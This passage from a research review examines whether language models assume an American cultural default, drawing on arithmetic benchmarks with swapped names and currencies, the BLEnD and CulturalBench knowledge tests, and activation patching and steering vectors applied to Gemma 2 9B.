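| Somalia | 2.5 | 0.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 5.9 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.3 to 5.9 points, which leaves out the 6.3-point fall for Phi-3 Medium. Of the 84 comparisons, 51 have a p-value below 0.05 in McNemar's test, and 18 would pass a Bonferroni correction for 84 tests. None of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mistral Saba is significant.

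The swap also helped on many problems. On the Somali version, Llama 3.1 8B failed 185 problems that it had solved in the original, but solved 114 that it had failed. The 5.9-point fall is the difference between these two groups. Some results would have changed even without the swap, because the models' answers vary between attempts.

Requiring three correct answers to each problem can make drops in accuracy look larger than a user would notice. If a model has a 97% chance of solving any problem on one attempt, it has a 91.3% chance of solving it three times in a row. If replacing the cultural details lowers the chance on one attempt to 96%, the chance of three correct answers falls to 88.5%, a drop of almost three points instead of one. The effect is weaker if the model fails the same problems every time.

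### Which errors the swap added

Karim and colleagues used a language model to sort 18,887 errors by type. Of these, 54.7% were mistakes in mathematical reasoning and 34.5% were mistakes in calculation. Only 4.5% involved family relationships and 4.0% involved units or currency, which suggests that few errors had an obviously cultural cause.

But these totals include errors on the original problems. Comparing the originals with the average adapted version gives a different picture:

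| Type of error | Original problems | Average adapted version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 133 |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | 48 |
| Family relationship | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| Unit or currency | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Relationships and currency account for about 43% of the added errors, so the cultural details seem to matter more directly than one would infer from the overall percentages.

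This breakdown is only a rough guide. The labelling model found no misread problems or unclear cases among more than 2,000 errors on the originals, which is odd, and it may have treated the two sets differently. The breakdown also lists almost the same number of errors for Llama 3.1 70B (3,276) as for the 8B model (3,272). The larger model should have about 1,000, given its accuracy, so the breakdown may count one model's errors twice.

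### Mistral Saba and Pakistan

Mistral trained its Saba model on text from the Middle East and South Asia. Saba solved about 87% of both the original problems and the Pakistani ones, and Karim and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the region helped it.

The evidence for this is weak. On the Pakistani version, Saba missed 48 problems it had solved in the original and solved 45 it had missed, for a net loss of three. Its net loss on the Haitian version was four, although nothing in its training would make it especially familiar with Haiti. Its largest fall on any version was 1.3 points, so it may cope well with changed wording in general. Since Saba did slightly worse on the Pakistani problems than on the originals, the result suggests at most that familiarity might prevent a loss, not that it improves arithmetic.

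### Five regions and five prompt styles

Tomar and colleagues adapted all 1,319 test problems for India, China, Japan and Korea, and made a combined African version based on Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o-mini to choose the replacements, and three graduate students of Indian origin checked the results. They tested six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, using five prompt styles. Some styles included a worked example, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning.

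The largest average fall was 0.13, or 13 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the African version. Most of it comes from one style of prompt:

| Prompt style | Original | African version |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.0% | 59.8% |
| One worked example | 75.1% | 71.3% |
| Step by step | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Step by step, with one example | 77.0% | 33.2% |
| Very short steps, with one example | 70.6% | 70.7% |

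In the fourth style, the same model scored between 72.6% and 74.1% on the other four adapted versions, so the drop to 33.2% looks more like a technical fault than a difficulty with African names. Without that row, the average fall is about 5 points.

Gemma 3 27B seemed to do slightly better on some adapted versions, with average gains of 0.013 for China, 0.009 for Africa and 0.003 for Japan. These gains come entirely from the two step-by-step styles without a length limit, in which its score on the original problems was unusually low. In the other three styles, it did worse on every adapted version. Its average score also fell by 0.11 on the Indian version, mostly because its score when given only the question fell from 93% to 57%.

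Some of these scores probably measure formatting more than arithmetic. Gemma 2 9B solved only 9% of the original problems when it received just the question, but 83% when it reasoned step by step with an example. The prompts required the answer after a row of hash signs, so a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong for putting the answer elsewhere. Qwen 2.5 72B gives a clearer comparison, because it solved about 94% of the originals in three of the prompt styles. In those styles, its accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.0 points when the cultural details were replaced, similar to what Karim and colleagues found.

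### Other reasons for a lower score

Models may have memorised the original problems, because GSM8K is public and its problems could have entered the training text. A model might then do better on the original wording. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility in *GSM-Symbolic*, where they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each. With new names and numbers, 21 of 25 models typically scored lower than on the originals.

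That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and accounted for the similarity between versions of the same problem. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained the result in four of those eight.

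If the numbers stay the same, a model that had memorised "8" as the answer to the chocolate problem would still get the version about Momna and Yusra right, as long as it recognised the problem. Memorisation could therefore hide a cultural effect as well as create the appearance of one.

Unfamiliar words could also cause errors because models split them into more tokens. In one example from Karim and colleagues, changing Amalia, Megan and Dior to Aleksandr, Nicolae and d'Albert lengthened a problem from 104 to 109 tokens. They do not claim that this caused any errors. Problems involving people and roles made up 90.7% of the set and 89.2% of the errors, so names do not stand out as a source of errors. Problems involving money made up 35.2% of the set and 44.8% of the errors, though these may be harder in any culture.

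Awkward replacements, such as the boxed spinach stew in the Pakistani chocolate problem, are another possible cause. The replacement script also seems to have left stray spaces in the adapted problems. One Surinamese problem says that the host "needs . 75 gift bags", with a space after the decimal point that isn't in the original. These spaces have nothing to do with Suriname, but they could affect every adapted version. Tomar and colleagues introduced a different risk by telling GPT-4o-mini to change units but not values. If a problem requires converting feet to inches, changing the units to metres and centimetres changes the correct answer.

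Finally, scores vary whenever names change. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by changing only names and similar details, such as foods, places and currencies:

| Model | Original | New names | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3 Small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 82.1% |
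| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |

Changing only the names did not lower the average score in five of the six models. Scores still varied between sets of 100 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.1 points. If this variation is independent across problems, the standard deviation would shrink to about half a point in a set of 1,198. That is enough to explain most of the drops for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Saba, but not an average drop of about 2 points across 14 models.

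### Replacing American names with other American names

Neither cultural study measured what happens when the replacements are also American. This is the placebo perturbation that the test needs. Lisa and Peter would become Megan and Scott, and their chocolate bars would become granola bars. The new problems would go through the same templates and script as the Pakistani ones, so they would have the same stray spaces. The effect of the culture is then the difference between two falls:

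cultural effect = fall with Pakistani details − fall with new American details

Several sets of American replacements would also show how much the score varies with the choice of names.

The control can't remove every rival explanation. Megan is a more common name than Momna, so researchers would need rare American names that split into as many tokens as the Pakistani ones. The United States has no other currency to substitute for dollars, so researchers would need to analyse problems about money separately. To rule out memorisation, they could write new problems set in Pakistan and adapt them to the United States. If models still did better on the American versions, familiarity with GSM8K could not be the reason.

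The test of new names by Mirzadeh and colleagues is close to this control, and Karim and colleagues tested two of the same models. With new names, Gemma 2 9B gained 1.6 points and Phi-3 Medium gained 2.8. With the six countries' details, Gemma lost 1.4 to 2.1 points and Phi-3 lost 1.7 to 6.3. This suggests that something in the cultural versions makes them harder. But the two studies used different numbers of problems, prompts and scoring rules, and only one had the stray spaces, so the comparison can't show that culture is the cause.

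### From a wrong answer to a cultural default

A fall in accuracy that remained after the control would show that a model's arithmetic depends on the cultural details, but it would not by itself show that the model had assumed an American setting. To reveal a default, the wrong answers have to point to a particular assumption.

In one GSM8K problem, a pet shop has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds, and the question is how many legs they have. The Somali version keeps the English text but changes the animals to *maroodi*, *shabeel* and *gorgor*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread *gorgor*, the replacement for "birds", as "giraffe" and counted 68 legs instead of 48. The model didn't know a Somali word, and an English speaker with perfect arithmetic would have the same trouble.

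One error with Haitian money may even be evidence against an American default. In a problem where filling a pool cost ".1" gourdes per cubic foot, GPT-4o used a price of 1 gourde and got 120 instead of 12. Karim and colleagues suggest that models do this because Haitians rarely use decimal fractions of a gourde. If so, the error came from something the model had learned about Haiti. A simpler possible explanation is the misplaced decimal point in the prompt ("HTG .1"). If a model converted the gourdes to dollars without being asked, that would be better evidence of an American default.

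### Reasoning models

The two cultural studies don't show whether the effect persists in current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Tomar and colleagues write that models with reasoning capabilities are less affected by cultural changes, but all six of their models are ordinary instruction-tuned ones, and step-by-step prompts narrowed the gap for only some of them. None of the 14 models in the study by Karim and colleagues is a dedicated reasoning model either.

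Tests that don't deliberately swap cultural details give some indirect evidence. A revised preprint of the template study, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), includes two early reasoning models from OpenAI. With new names and numbers, o1-mini's score rose from 93% to 94.5%, while o1-preview's fell from 96% to 92.7%. The original set had only 100 problems, so either change could be due to chance.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on problems with irrelevant remarks added, a change that had lowered scores sharply in 2024. Scores still fell at first. But when another model checked the remarks, it classified only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant, and on those problems scores fell by at most 2 points, which was not significant. Much of the apparent weakness had come from ambiguous problems. Cultural versions, such as the one about plane tickets for a brother-in-law,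 need the same check.

High scores will make it more difficult to use GSM8K to test whether cultural swaps affect models. A model that solves 99% of the original problems has few near the limit of its ability, so a swap could make the problems harder for it without changing many answers. Researchers could test harder problems instead, with American replacements as the control.

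## Benchmarks of everyday cultural knowledge

Arithmetic problems mention a culture only in passing, but other tests ask directly about everyday life, such as what children eat at school or which sport people play indoors. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions with an answer key. Written sources seldom record these habits, so researchers have to ask people who grew up with them.

### How BLEnD works

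*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Native speakers from each place wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and working life. The researchers removed any question that suited only one country and turned the rest into 500 templates. They then inserted the name of each place into each template, as in "What is a common school cafeteria food in South Korea?"

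The benchmark has about 52,600 questions, but many of them overlap. The 500 templates and 16 places give 8,000 combinations. Most of these appear in both English and a local language, for a total of 15,000 short-answer questions. The other 37,600 are multiple-choice questions in English, many of which repeat a question with different wrong options.

Five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three short answers each. They had to have lived there for more than half their lives, although the researchers relaxed this rule for North Korea. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, for half of the places and directly for the other half. If someone said they didn't know an answer, the researchers asked someone else. One or two local reviewers removed answers that made no sense, merged different wordings of the same answer and translated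 everything into English.

Four of the five South Koreans named kimchi as a common cafeteria food and three named rice. A model gets the point for either, because a short answer counts as correct if any of the five people gave it. This rule can reward an American default. When asked for the most popular indoor sport, all five Americans said basketball, and so did at least one person in each of Mexico, Spain, Greece, Iran, Azerbaijan and both Koreas. A model that answered "basketball" everywhere would therefore be marked correct in at least half of the 16 places.

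The multiple-choice version accepts only the answer with the most votes, and takes its wrong options from other places. One question asks for a common snack for preschool children in Assam, a state in India:

| Option | Place it comes from |
|---|---|
| Finger-shaped biscuit | North Korea |
| Jam sandwiches | Algeria |
| Semolina | Assam |
| Toast | Greece |

People from the same place often disagreed, and the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. Translation also changed some of the questions. The English version of one question asks for a popular weekend activity for a family with a child, and Americans suggested going to a park. The Hausa version asks which housework children like to do at weekends, so people in northern Nigeria answered "sweep" and "washing". A model that suggests the park in reply to the English question about northern Nigeria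 will be marked wrong, even though its answer may be good.

### How CulturalBench works

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built the questions in *CulturalBench* from things people had noticed in their own cultures, such as Singaporeans' habit of reserving seats with packets of tissues, rather than from shared templates. An AI helper turned each observation into a question with four options. Contributors could then try their questions on a model and revise them to make them harder. Scores on CulturalBench therefore probably understate how well models know more ordinary facts.

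Five nationals who had mainly lived in the relevant region before age 18 checked each question. They could select several options, or say that none was right or that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 regions. The rule makes the answer key more reliable than BLEnD's, but it removes questions about customs on which people from the same region differ.

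The easy version of the benchmark is multiple choice. The hard version turns each option into a separate true-or-false question, such as whether "tissue" is a correct answer to "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" A model scores only if it judges all four options correctly, so random guessing earns about 6%, compared with 25% on the easy version.

This format allows questions with several right answers, and there are 142 of them. For example, people in China commonly eat with chopsticks but also use spoons, so a model has to accept both. In the hard version, models averaged 21% on these questions and 50% on questions with one right answer, while the difference for people was only 6 points. The models often accepted the most typical answer and rejected another that was also true.

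OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, scored 89.6% on the easy version and about 61% on the hard one. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models can guess their way through the easy version. They found that always choosing the option most closely associated with the country's name, without reading the question, scored 40%. The hard version's scoring rule, which requires a model to judge all four options correctly, could also produce much of the drop. If a model judges each option correctly 88.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right 61% of the time (0.885⁴).

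### Scores from 2024 and the effect of language

BLEnD's original results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested have long been replaced. On short-answer questions asked in the local language, the 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4 performed best, but its scores varied by up to 57 points between places.

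Whether models did better in the local language or in English depended on how much text exists in the local language. They answered questions about Spanish- and Chinese-speaking places better in the local language, but did better in English on questions about places where people speak Azerbaijani, Sundanese (spoken in West Java) or Amharic (spoken in Ethiopia). Myung and colleagues conclude that a local language helps only when the model is proficient enough in it. Because the questions name the place in both languages, this comparison measures only the language part of the explicit–implicit gap. Translation differences, like the one in the Hausa question, add some error to the measurement.

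Reviewers also sorted a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers by type and labelled 48% of those for Ethiopia as stereotyped. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered food questions with *seblak*, a well-known local dish, whatever the question was.

Whether an answer is a stereotype depends on the question. Four of the five Algerians answered "couscous" when asked about street food, perhaps because the Arabic wording can also mean traditional dishes. All five people from Assam named Bihu as the holiday when families reunite. These answers are correct, but a model that gave them to every question about Algerian food or Assamese holidays would be relying on a stereotype. Some of its answers would still be right, so the problem would be hard to see from its score.

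Other mistakes reflected the culture or language of a neighbouring country. GPT-4 answered many questions about North Korea from a South Korean perspective, and 18% of its answers in the sample used words used only in the South. When asked about Azerbaijan, it often described other countries in the Caucasus and sometimes replied in Turkish. A cultural default can therefore persist even when the question names the place, and it is not always American.

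### Quiz questions in six languages

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (July 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of everyday knowledge. They published 3,300 multiple-choice questions from an online quiz collection, in English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5.

The models were more accurate on science and history than on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that a merchant gives Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. In a small comparison, human players did gradually worse as questions on a topic became harder, while the models did about equally badly on easy and hard questions in the topics where they were weak.

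Average accuracy on the same questions was 51% in English and French but 45% to 47% in the other four languages. The collection is much larger in French, so its questions may favour what French speakers know. That could explain why some of the strongest models did better in French than in English. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 66% in French and 63% in English.

These results are a useful comparison for tests of cultural defaults. The name of a film character's pin doesn't depend on where the user lives, so the six-point drop from English to Dutch can't come from assuming the wrong country. If a model's score on questions about Dutch customs also drops six points when the prompt is in Dutch, the most likely cause is weaker recall in that language.

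### Why a high score can hide a default

A question about snacks "in Assam" names the place, so a good answer shows what the model knows but not what it would assume.

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, measured how much this matters for Portugal. They had students write 327 questions in Portuguese that people in Portugal would understand without any mention of the country. The guidelines give "Who was the first king?" as an example. For comparison, the researchers made 232 questions by BLEnD's method, which puts the country in the question. They ran both sets twice, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

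| Model | Unmarked questions, alone | Unmarked questions, with instruction | BLEnD-style questions, alone | BLEnD-style questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 57.2 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The instruction more than doubled Gemini's score on the unmarked questions, so the model had the knowledge but often didn't use it. The instruction made almost no difference on the BLEnD-style questions, and those scores alone would give no sign of the problem.

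Gervásio is a version of Llama trained further on European Portuguese. On the unmarked questions, it scored 14 points higher than Llama without the instruction but 2 points lower with the instruction. The extra training seems to have changed which country the model assumes, without adding to what it knows about Portugal. On the BLEnD-style questions, the two models differed by only about 2 points.

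The 42-point gain for Gemini is probably larger than ordinary users would see. The guidelines called for questions that ChatGPT and similar models would get wrong, and for answers that differ from those in other Portuguese-speaking countries. Both rules favour questions on which a cultural default leads to a wrong answer. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a Brazilian answer from a refusal or a request for the user's country. LocQA's questions about laws and institutions avoid the scoring problem because its judge checks for particular countries' answers.

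### Deleting the country from the question

Researchers can also turn a knowledge benchmark into a test of defaults. If they delete "in Assam" from the question about preschool snacks, semolina is no longer the only right answer. Each of the four options is correct for one place, so the model's choice gives some evidence of which place it assumes.

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, did this in May 2026. They took BLEnD's existing translations of each question in eight languages and had GPT-5.2 remove the place names and translate the options. They paired each language with one country:

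| Language | Country |
|---|---|
| English | United States |
| Spanish | Mexico |
| Chinese | China |
| Arabic | Algeria |
| Indonesian | Indonesia |
| Korean | South Korea |
| Greek | Greece |
| Persian | Iran |

The final test had 391 multiple-choice items in each language, based on 79 questions. The researchers had another model check 240 items from the full set and reviewed its objections by hand. About 2% of the checked items still contained the place name, and 7% had minor faults in the translated options.

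The test used three open models from 2024. These are the results with no information about the user:

| Model | Chose the American answer | Average for each of the other seven countries | Same answer in any two languages | Same answer in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 7.7% | 48% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 8.0% | 56% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.6% | 8.0% | 69% | 36% |

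The percentages for single countries are low because the options came from all 16 places in BLEnD. All three models chose the American answer more often than any other country's, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as the average for the other seven. This fits a mild American default, but it could also arise if some countries' answers were available more often than others'. An American answer may also be the most ordinary one in many countries, as basketball is among indoor sports. Asking people from countries outside the test to choose between the same options would show how much of the American lead comes from answers that are ordinary in many countries.

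Some agreement between languages would occur by chance. With four equally popular options, two random answers match 25% of the time. The researchers therefore used a version of Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Gemma, this gives (0.686 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama scored 0.41 and Qwen 0.31. In their version, an invalid reply never counts as matching another reply, so a model can't raise its score by failing in the same way in several languages.

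If the user's country is unknown, a model could reasonably give the Greek answer in Greek and the Korean answer in Korean, so disagreement between languages isn't necessarily a fault. To check for this pattern, Resck and colleagues measured how much each model's preference for each country grew between its first and last layers, the successive steps in which it processes a prompt. For seven of the eight countries in Llama, and six in each of the other two models, the preference grew most or second most when the prompt was in that country's language.

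But the effect was small. Compared with other languages, a country's own language added 4.4 percentage points to the growth in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen. With Arabic prompts, all three models moved more towards American answers than towards those of any other country, including Algeria. Answers in two languages differed at least 31% of the time, so adapting to local culture probably explains only part of the disagreement. Uneven skill in the languages, faulty translations and near-ties between options could explain some of the rest.

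The test also treats only Mexico's answer as local for Spanish, so a model that gives Spain's answer doesn't count as having adapted to the language.

When the prompt began by stating a nationality, as in "You are a person from Mexico", the models chose that country's answer 42% (Qwen), 50% (Llama) and 58% (Gemma) of the time. Their average kappa rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the prompt's language still influenced their answers. On a sample of BLEnD's original English questions about the same countries, they were right 63% to 73% of the time. The models may be less capable in the other seven languages, which could explain part of the difference.

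The researchers then trained the models to prefer whichever answer they had given in the most languages. This raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10, but consistency does not rule out a cultural default, because a model that gave the American answer in all eight languages would have perfect agreement. The rewarded answers leaned further towards the United States, which supplied 17% of them for Gemma. After training, none of the models chose American answers much more often, and Gemma chose them slightly less often. But Llama's accuracy on the original BLEnD questions about the eight countries fell from 70% to 62%. The researchers recommend this training only when the user's country is known, because otherwise it is often appropriate for a model to adapt to the language.

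### Is culture more than a list of facts?

Several surveys criticize benchmarks for reducing culture to fixed facts about traditions and preferences, usually in multiple-choice form, as Mosolova and Seddah note. Members of a culture also know when a custom applies, who ignores it and what breaking it would mean. For example, someone could learn that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues and still not know whether it is rude to move one.

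Branco and colleagues have more specific criticisms of BLEnD. Its questions often ask what people "usually" do, such as what young people in Spain usually drink in nightclubs. They argue that these generalisations invite clichés because they have exceptions, and different people notice different exceptions. Using the same templates everywhere also imposes one country's concerns on another. For example, BLEnD asks what the main dish is at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. Branco and colleagues think that members of a culture should decide for themselves what to ask about.

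Their own benchmark addresses only part of the objection. It avoids shared templates and replaces uncertain facts with firmer ones, but it is still a list of facts. Its guidelines require every question to have one short, factual answer that anyone who grew up in Portugal would know. This format suits questions about kings and revolutions better than questions about breakfasts or family visits, where customs vary between households.

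Defenders of factual benchmarks can reply that facts matter to users. A model that doesn't know what Ethiopian children eat at school can't help a teacher there plan a menu, however well it understands culture in general, so a low score is informative even if a high one isn't enough. Myung and colleagues also don't claim that their data represents everyone in a region, and they acknowledge that five people per question is few.

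BLEnD's scoring could also capture more of the variation within a culture. The dataset includes how many people gave each answer, but the scoring ignores these counts. Researchers could ask a model the same question many times and compare how often it gives each answer with how often people did. If two of five people named basketball, two indoor football and one seven-a-side football, a model that always said "basketball" would lose points for missing the other answers. This would need far more than five people per question, since one person's answer currently changes a share by 20 percentage points.

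A different response is to test how facts about different countries fit together. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that does this for 170 countries. In each of nine areas, including food, religion, holidays and currency, the researchers asked eight models the same question about every country. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to a list of possible answers, then used them to calculate how similar each pair of countries was.

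Two numbers summarise the resulting map of similarities. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains, from 1 if every country has the same answers to 170 if no two countries have anything in common. The spectral gap ratio measures how far countries share a dominant pattern. Together, they sort the nine areas into four types:

| | Countries mostly agree | Countries mostly differ |
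|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | House numbers | Religion, where countries form separate blocks |
| Many patterns | Food, where global staples coexist with regional cuisines | Currency |

The researchers compared the models with 80 people from 16 world regions, who ranked the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. All eight models treated food like currency, as if neighbouring countries' cuisines had nothing in common. The researchers think the models have learned national foods as separate, stereotyped labels. The evidence is less clear for national dishes, because the people surveyed also ranked those near currency. Their rankings also reflect their expectations, which may differ from what people in 170 countries actually eat.

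Larger models were not reliably better. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model came first, ahead of the 70-billion one, and Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion models scored about the same. The study tested only open models, and only in English, so larger commercial models could behave differently.

The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts how useful a model is. They had GPT-4o play users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users in 1,200 conversations. A model judge found that the Llama models that had done well on the map asked better questions about the user and suggested more suitable recipes. Seven of the volunteers then rated some of the conversations. They ranked the models in much the same order as the judge, but they found the recipes repetitive and shallow, with many clichés and minor variations on a single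 dish.

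## Cultural defaults in a model's internal activations

Answering in Japanese, GPT-4o said a pumpkin was orange, but it gave the right colour once the question mentioned Japan, so it had the local knowledge and failed to use it. The cause is less clear when a model gets a Somali custom wrong even though the prompt names Somalia. The model may never have learned the custom, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Developers need to know which, because a better prompt may be enough if the model has learned the custom, but otherwise it needs more training data.

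Researchers can look for evidence of cultural defaults inside the model. After each layer, a model has a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the later layers use to compute the answer. With an open model, researchers can record the activations, change some of them partway through and let the model finish. This is also a perturbation, but it changes a step in the computation instead of a detail in the prompt.

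### Copying an activation between prompts

Activation patching copies part of a model's computation on one prompt into its computation on another. Veselovsky and colleagues used it to find where Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, settles on a local answer. One example uses two versions of a question:

| Prompt | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey. Answer:" | 1 |
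| Source | The same text in Russian, with the names labelled A and B | B |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Russian prompt and save the last token's activation after one layer.
2. Run the model on the English prompt up to the same layer.
3. Replace the last token's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of each label.

The researchers repeated this for every layer. The different labels help show what the copied activation contributed. If the model still answers "1", the copy had no effect. If it answers "B", which isn't an option in the English prompt, the copy carried over the finished answer. If it answers "2", the English prompt's label for Sergey, the copy contained something that favoured the Russian name but had not yet become a label.

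Activations copied from early layers had little effect, because the later layers drew on the English prompt again and overwrote them. Activations copied from late layers produced the Russian prompt's label. In between, the probability of "2" jumped at layer 23 and dropped at layer 30. The same layers mattered when both prompts were in the local language and only the source prompt stated where the user lived. The jump was larger there, which fits the explicit–implicit gap.

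If both prompts list George first, the copied activation could have represented "the second option" rather than Russia, since either would change the answer from 1 to 2. Reversing the order of the names in one of the prompts would distinguish these explanations.

### Adding a country to the activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Veselovsky and colleagues made one for each country by comparing prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey":

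v = mean activation with the country stated − mean activation without it

new activation = old activation + α × v

Both means are taken over many questions, using the last token's activation at one layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each question and leaves the usual effect of the sentence about Turkey. The weight α scales this effect, so a weight of 1 adds it once and a negative weight subtracts it.

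The researchers tried weights from −2 to 2 at layers 15 to 30. The vectors began to make answers more local at about layer 19 and continued to do so until layer 28, which overlaps with the range from patching. Subtracting a vector made the answers more American. The table gives the percentage of local answers when the model chose between a local and an American option:

| Country | No country stated | Average of other countries' vectors | The country's own vector | Country stated |
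|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

On average, a country's own vector produced a little under half the improvement that stating the country did. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best layer and weight for each country.

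The vectors also worked on prompts unlike those used to make them. Vectors from English prompts made answers in other languages more local. A vector made only from questions about names raised the share of local answers by 24 percentage points for cities, 8 for the o1-distilled questions about food and laws, and 2 for CulturalBench. The effect was largest on the task most similar to names, since names and cities both require a guess about the user, although the researchers conclude that the vectors do not depend on the task. CulturalBench left less room for improvement, but the vector also achieved a smaller fraction of the gain from stating the country there, about a sixth compared with two fifths for cities.

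The average of other countries' vectors is harder to interpret, because in a test with two options it could work just by pushing the model away from America. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore also used a five-option version of the test. The averaged vector raised the share of Russian answers by 28 points, from 29% to 57%. If it had only replaced American answers with an even mix of the other four countries' answers, the Russian share would have risen by at most 18 points, even if every non-Russian answer had originally been American. French answers rose only from 23% to 29%, which avoiding America could easily explain.

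Some vectors seem to represent a region more than a country. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the French vector produced the cancan and the Russian one the khorovod, a circle dance. But the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model placed in the Levant, and the Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, which is from Tamil Nadu in India. A test that offers only a local and an American answer can't reveal this kind of mistake.

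In longer replies, steering mostly led to fewer stereotypes than stating the country. The stereotyping score given by GPT-4o, the judge, fell from 0.40 to 0.16 for the English replies. The scores for Russian and Turkish also fell, Bengali hardly changed, and French rose from 0.19 to 0.27. The margins of error are mostly between 0.06 and 0.10, so the English result is the clearest. The judge also rated the steered replies as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, so a weaker push towards the country, with less local content, can't fully explain the drop in stereotypes.

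### Which country an answer resembles

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, tested whether activations contain information about countries. They collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, removed the country names and trained a linear classifier to predict the country from Gemma 2 9B's activations. A linear classifier can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so any information it finds is fairly easy to extract.

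The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% by chance. The score falls when the classifier misses a country's statements or wrongly assigns others to it, and every country counts equally. A perfect score was impossible because many statements, such as "tea is popular", are true of several countries, and because the list treated England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate countries. Some of the success may come from vocabulary, since a mention of slurping noodles narrows down the countries by itself. Comparing this result with that of a classifier trained only on the words would show how much the model's processing adds.

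The score was above 30% at every layer, so information about the country isn't confined to the layers where steering worked. Namazifard and Galke Poech (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found culture-specific neurons (single units within a layer) mainly in the upper layers. These results need not conflict, because a classifier can detect information in layers where changing it would have little effect on the answer.

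Khanuja and colleagues then measured the model's default with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One feature for olives and olive oil was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The most distinctive features for Russia concerned sanctions and international relations instead of food or customs. The researchers averaged the features for each country's statements to create a profile, then subtracted the average of all 22 profiles from each one. They could then find the profile that most resembled a given reply.

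When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of replies were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. An even split would give each country about 4.5%. However, the method assigns every reply to a country, even one with no obvious cultural content, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. The 24 prompts came from Veselovsky and colleagues' study, and one of them asks about the Titanic, a British ship bound for New York. The figures therefore show which country profiles the replies most resembled, but not that 60% of the replies had American or British content.

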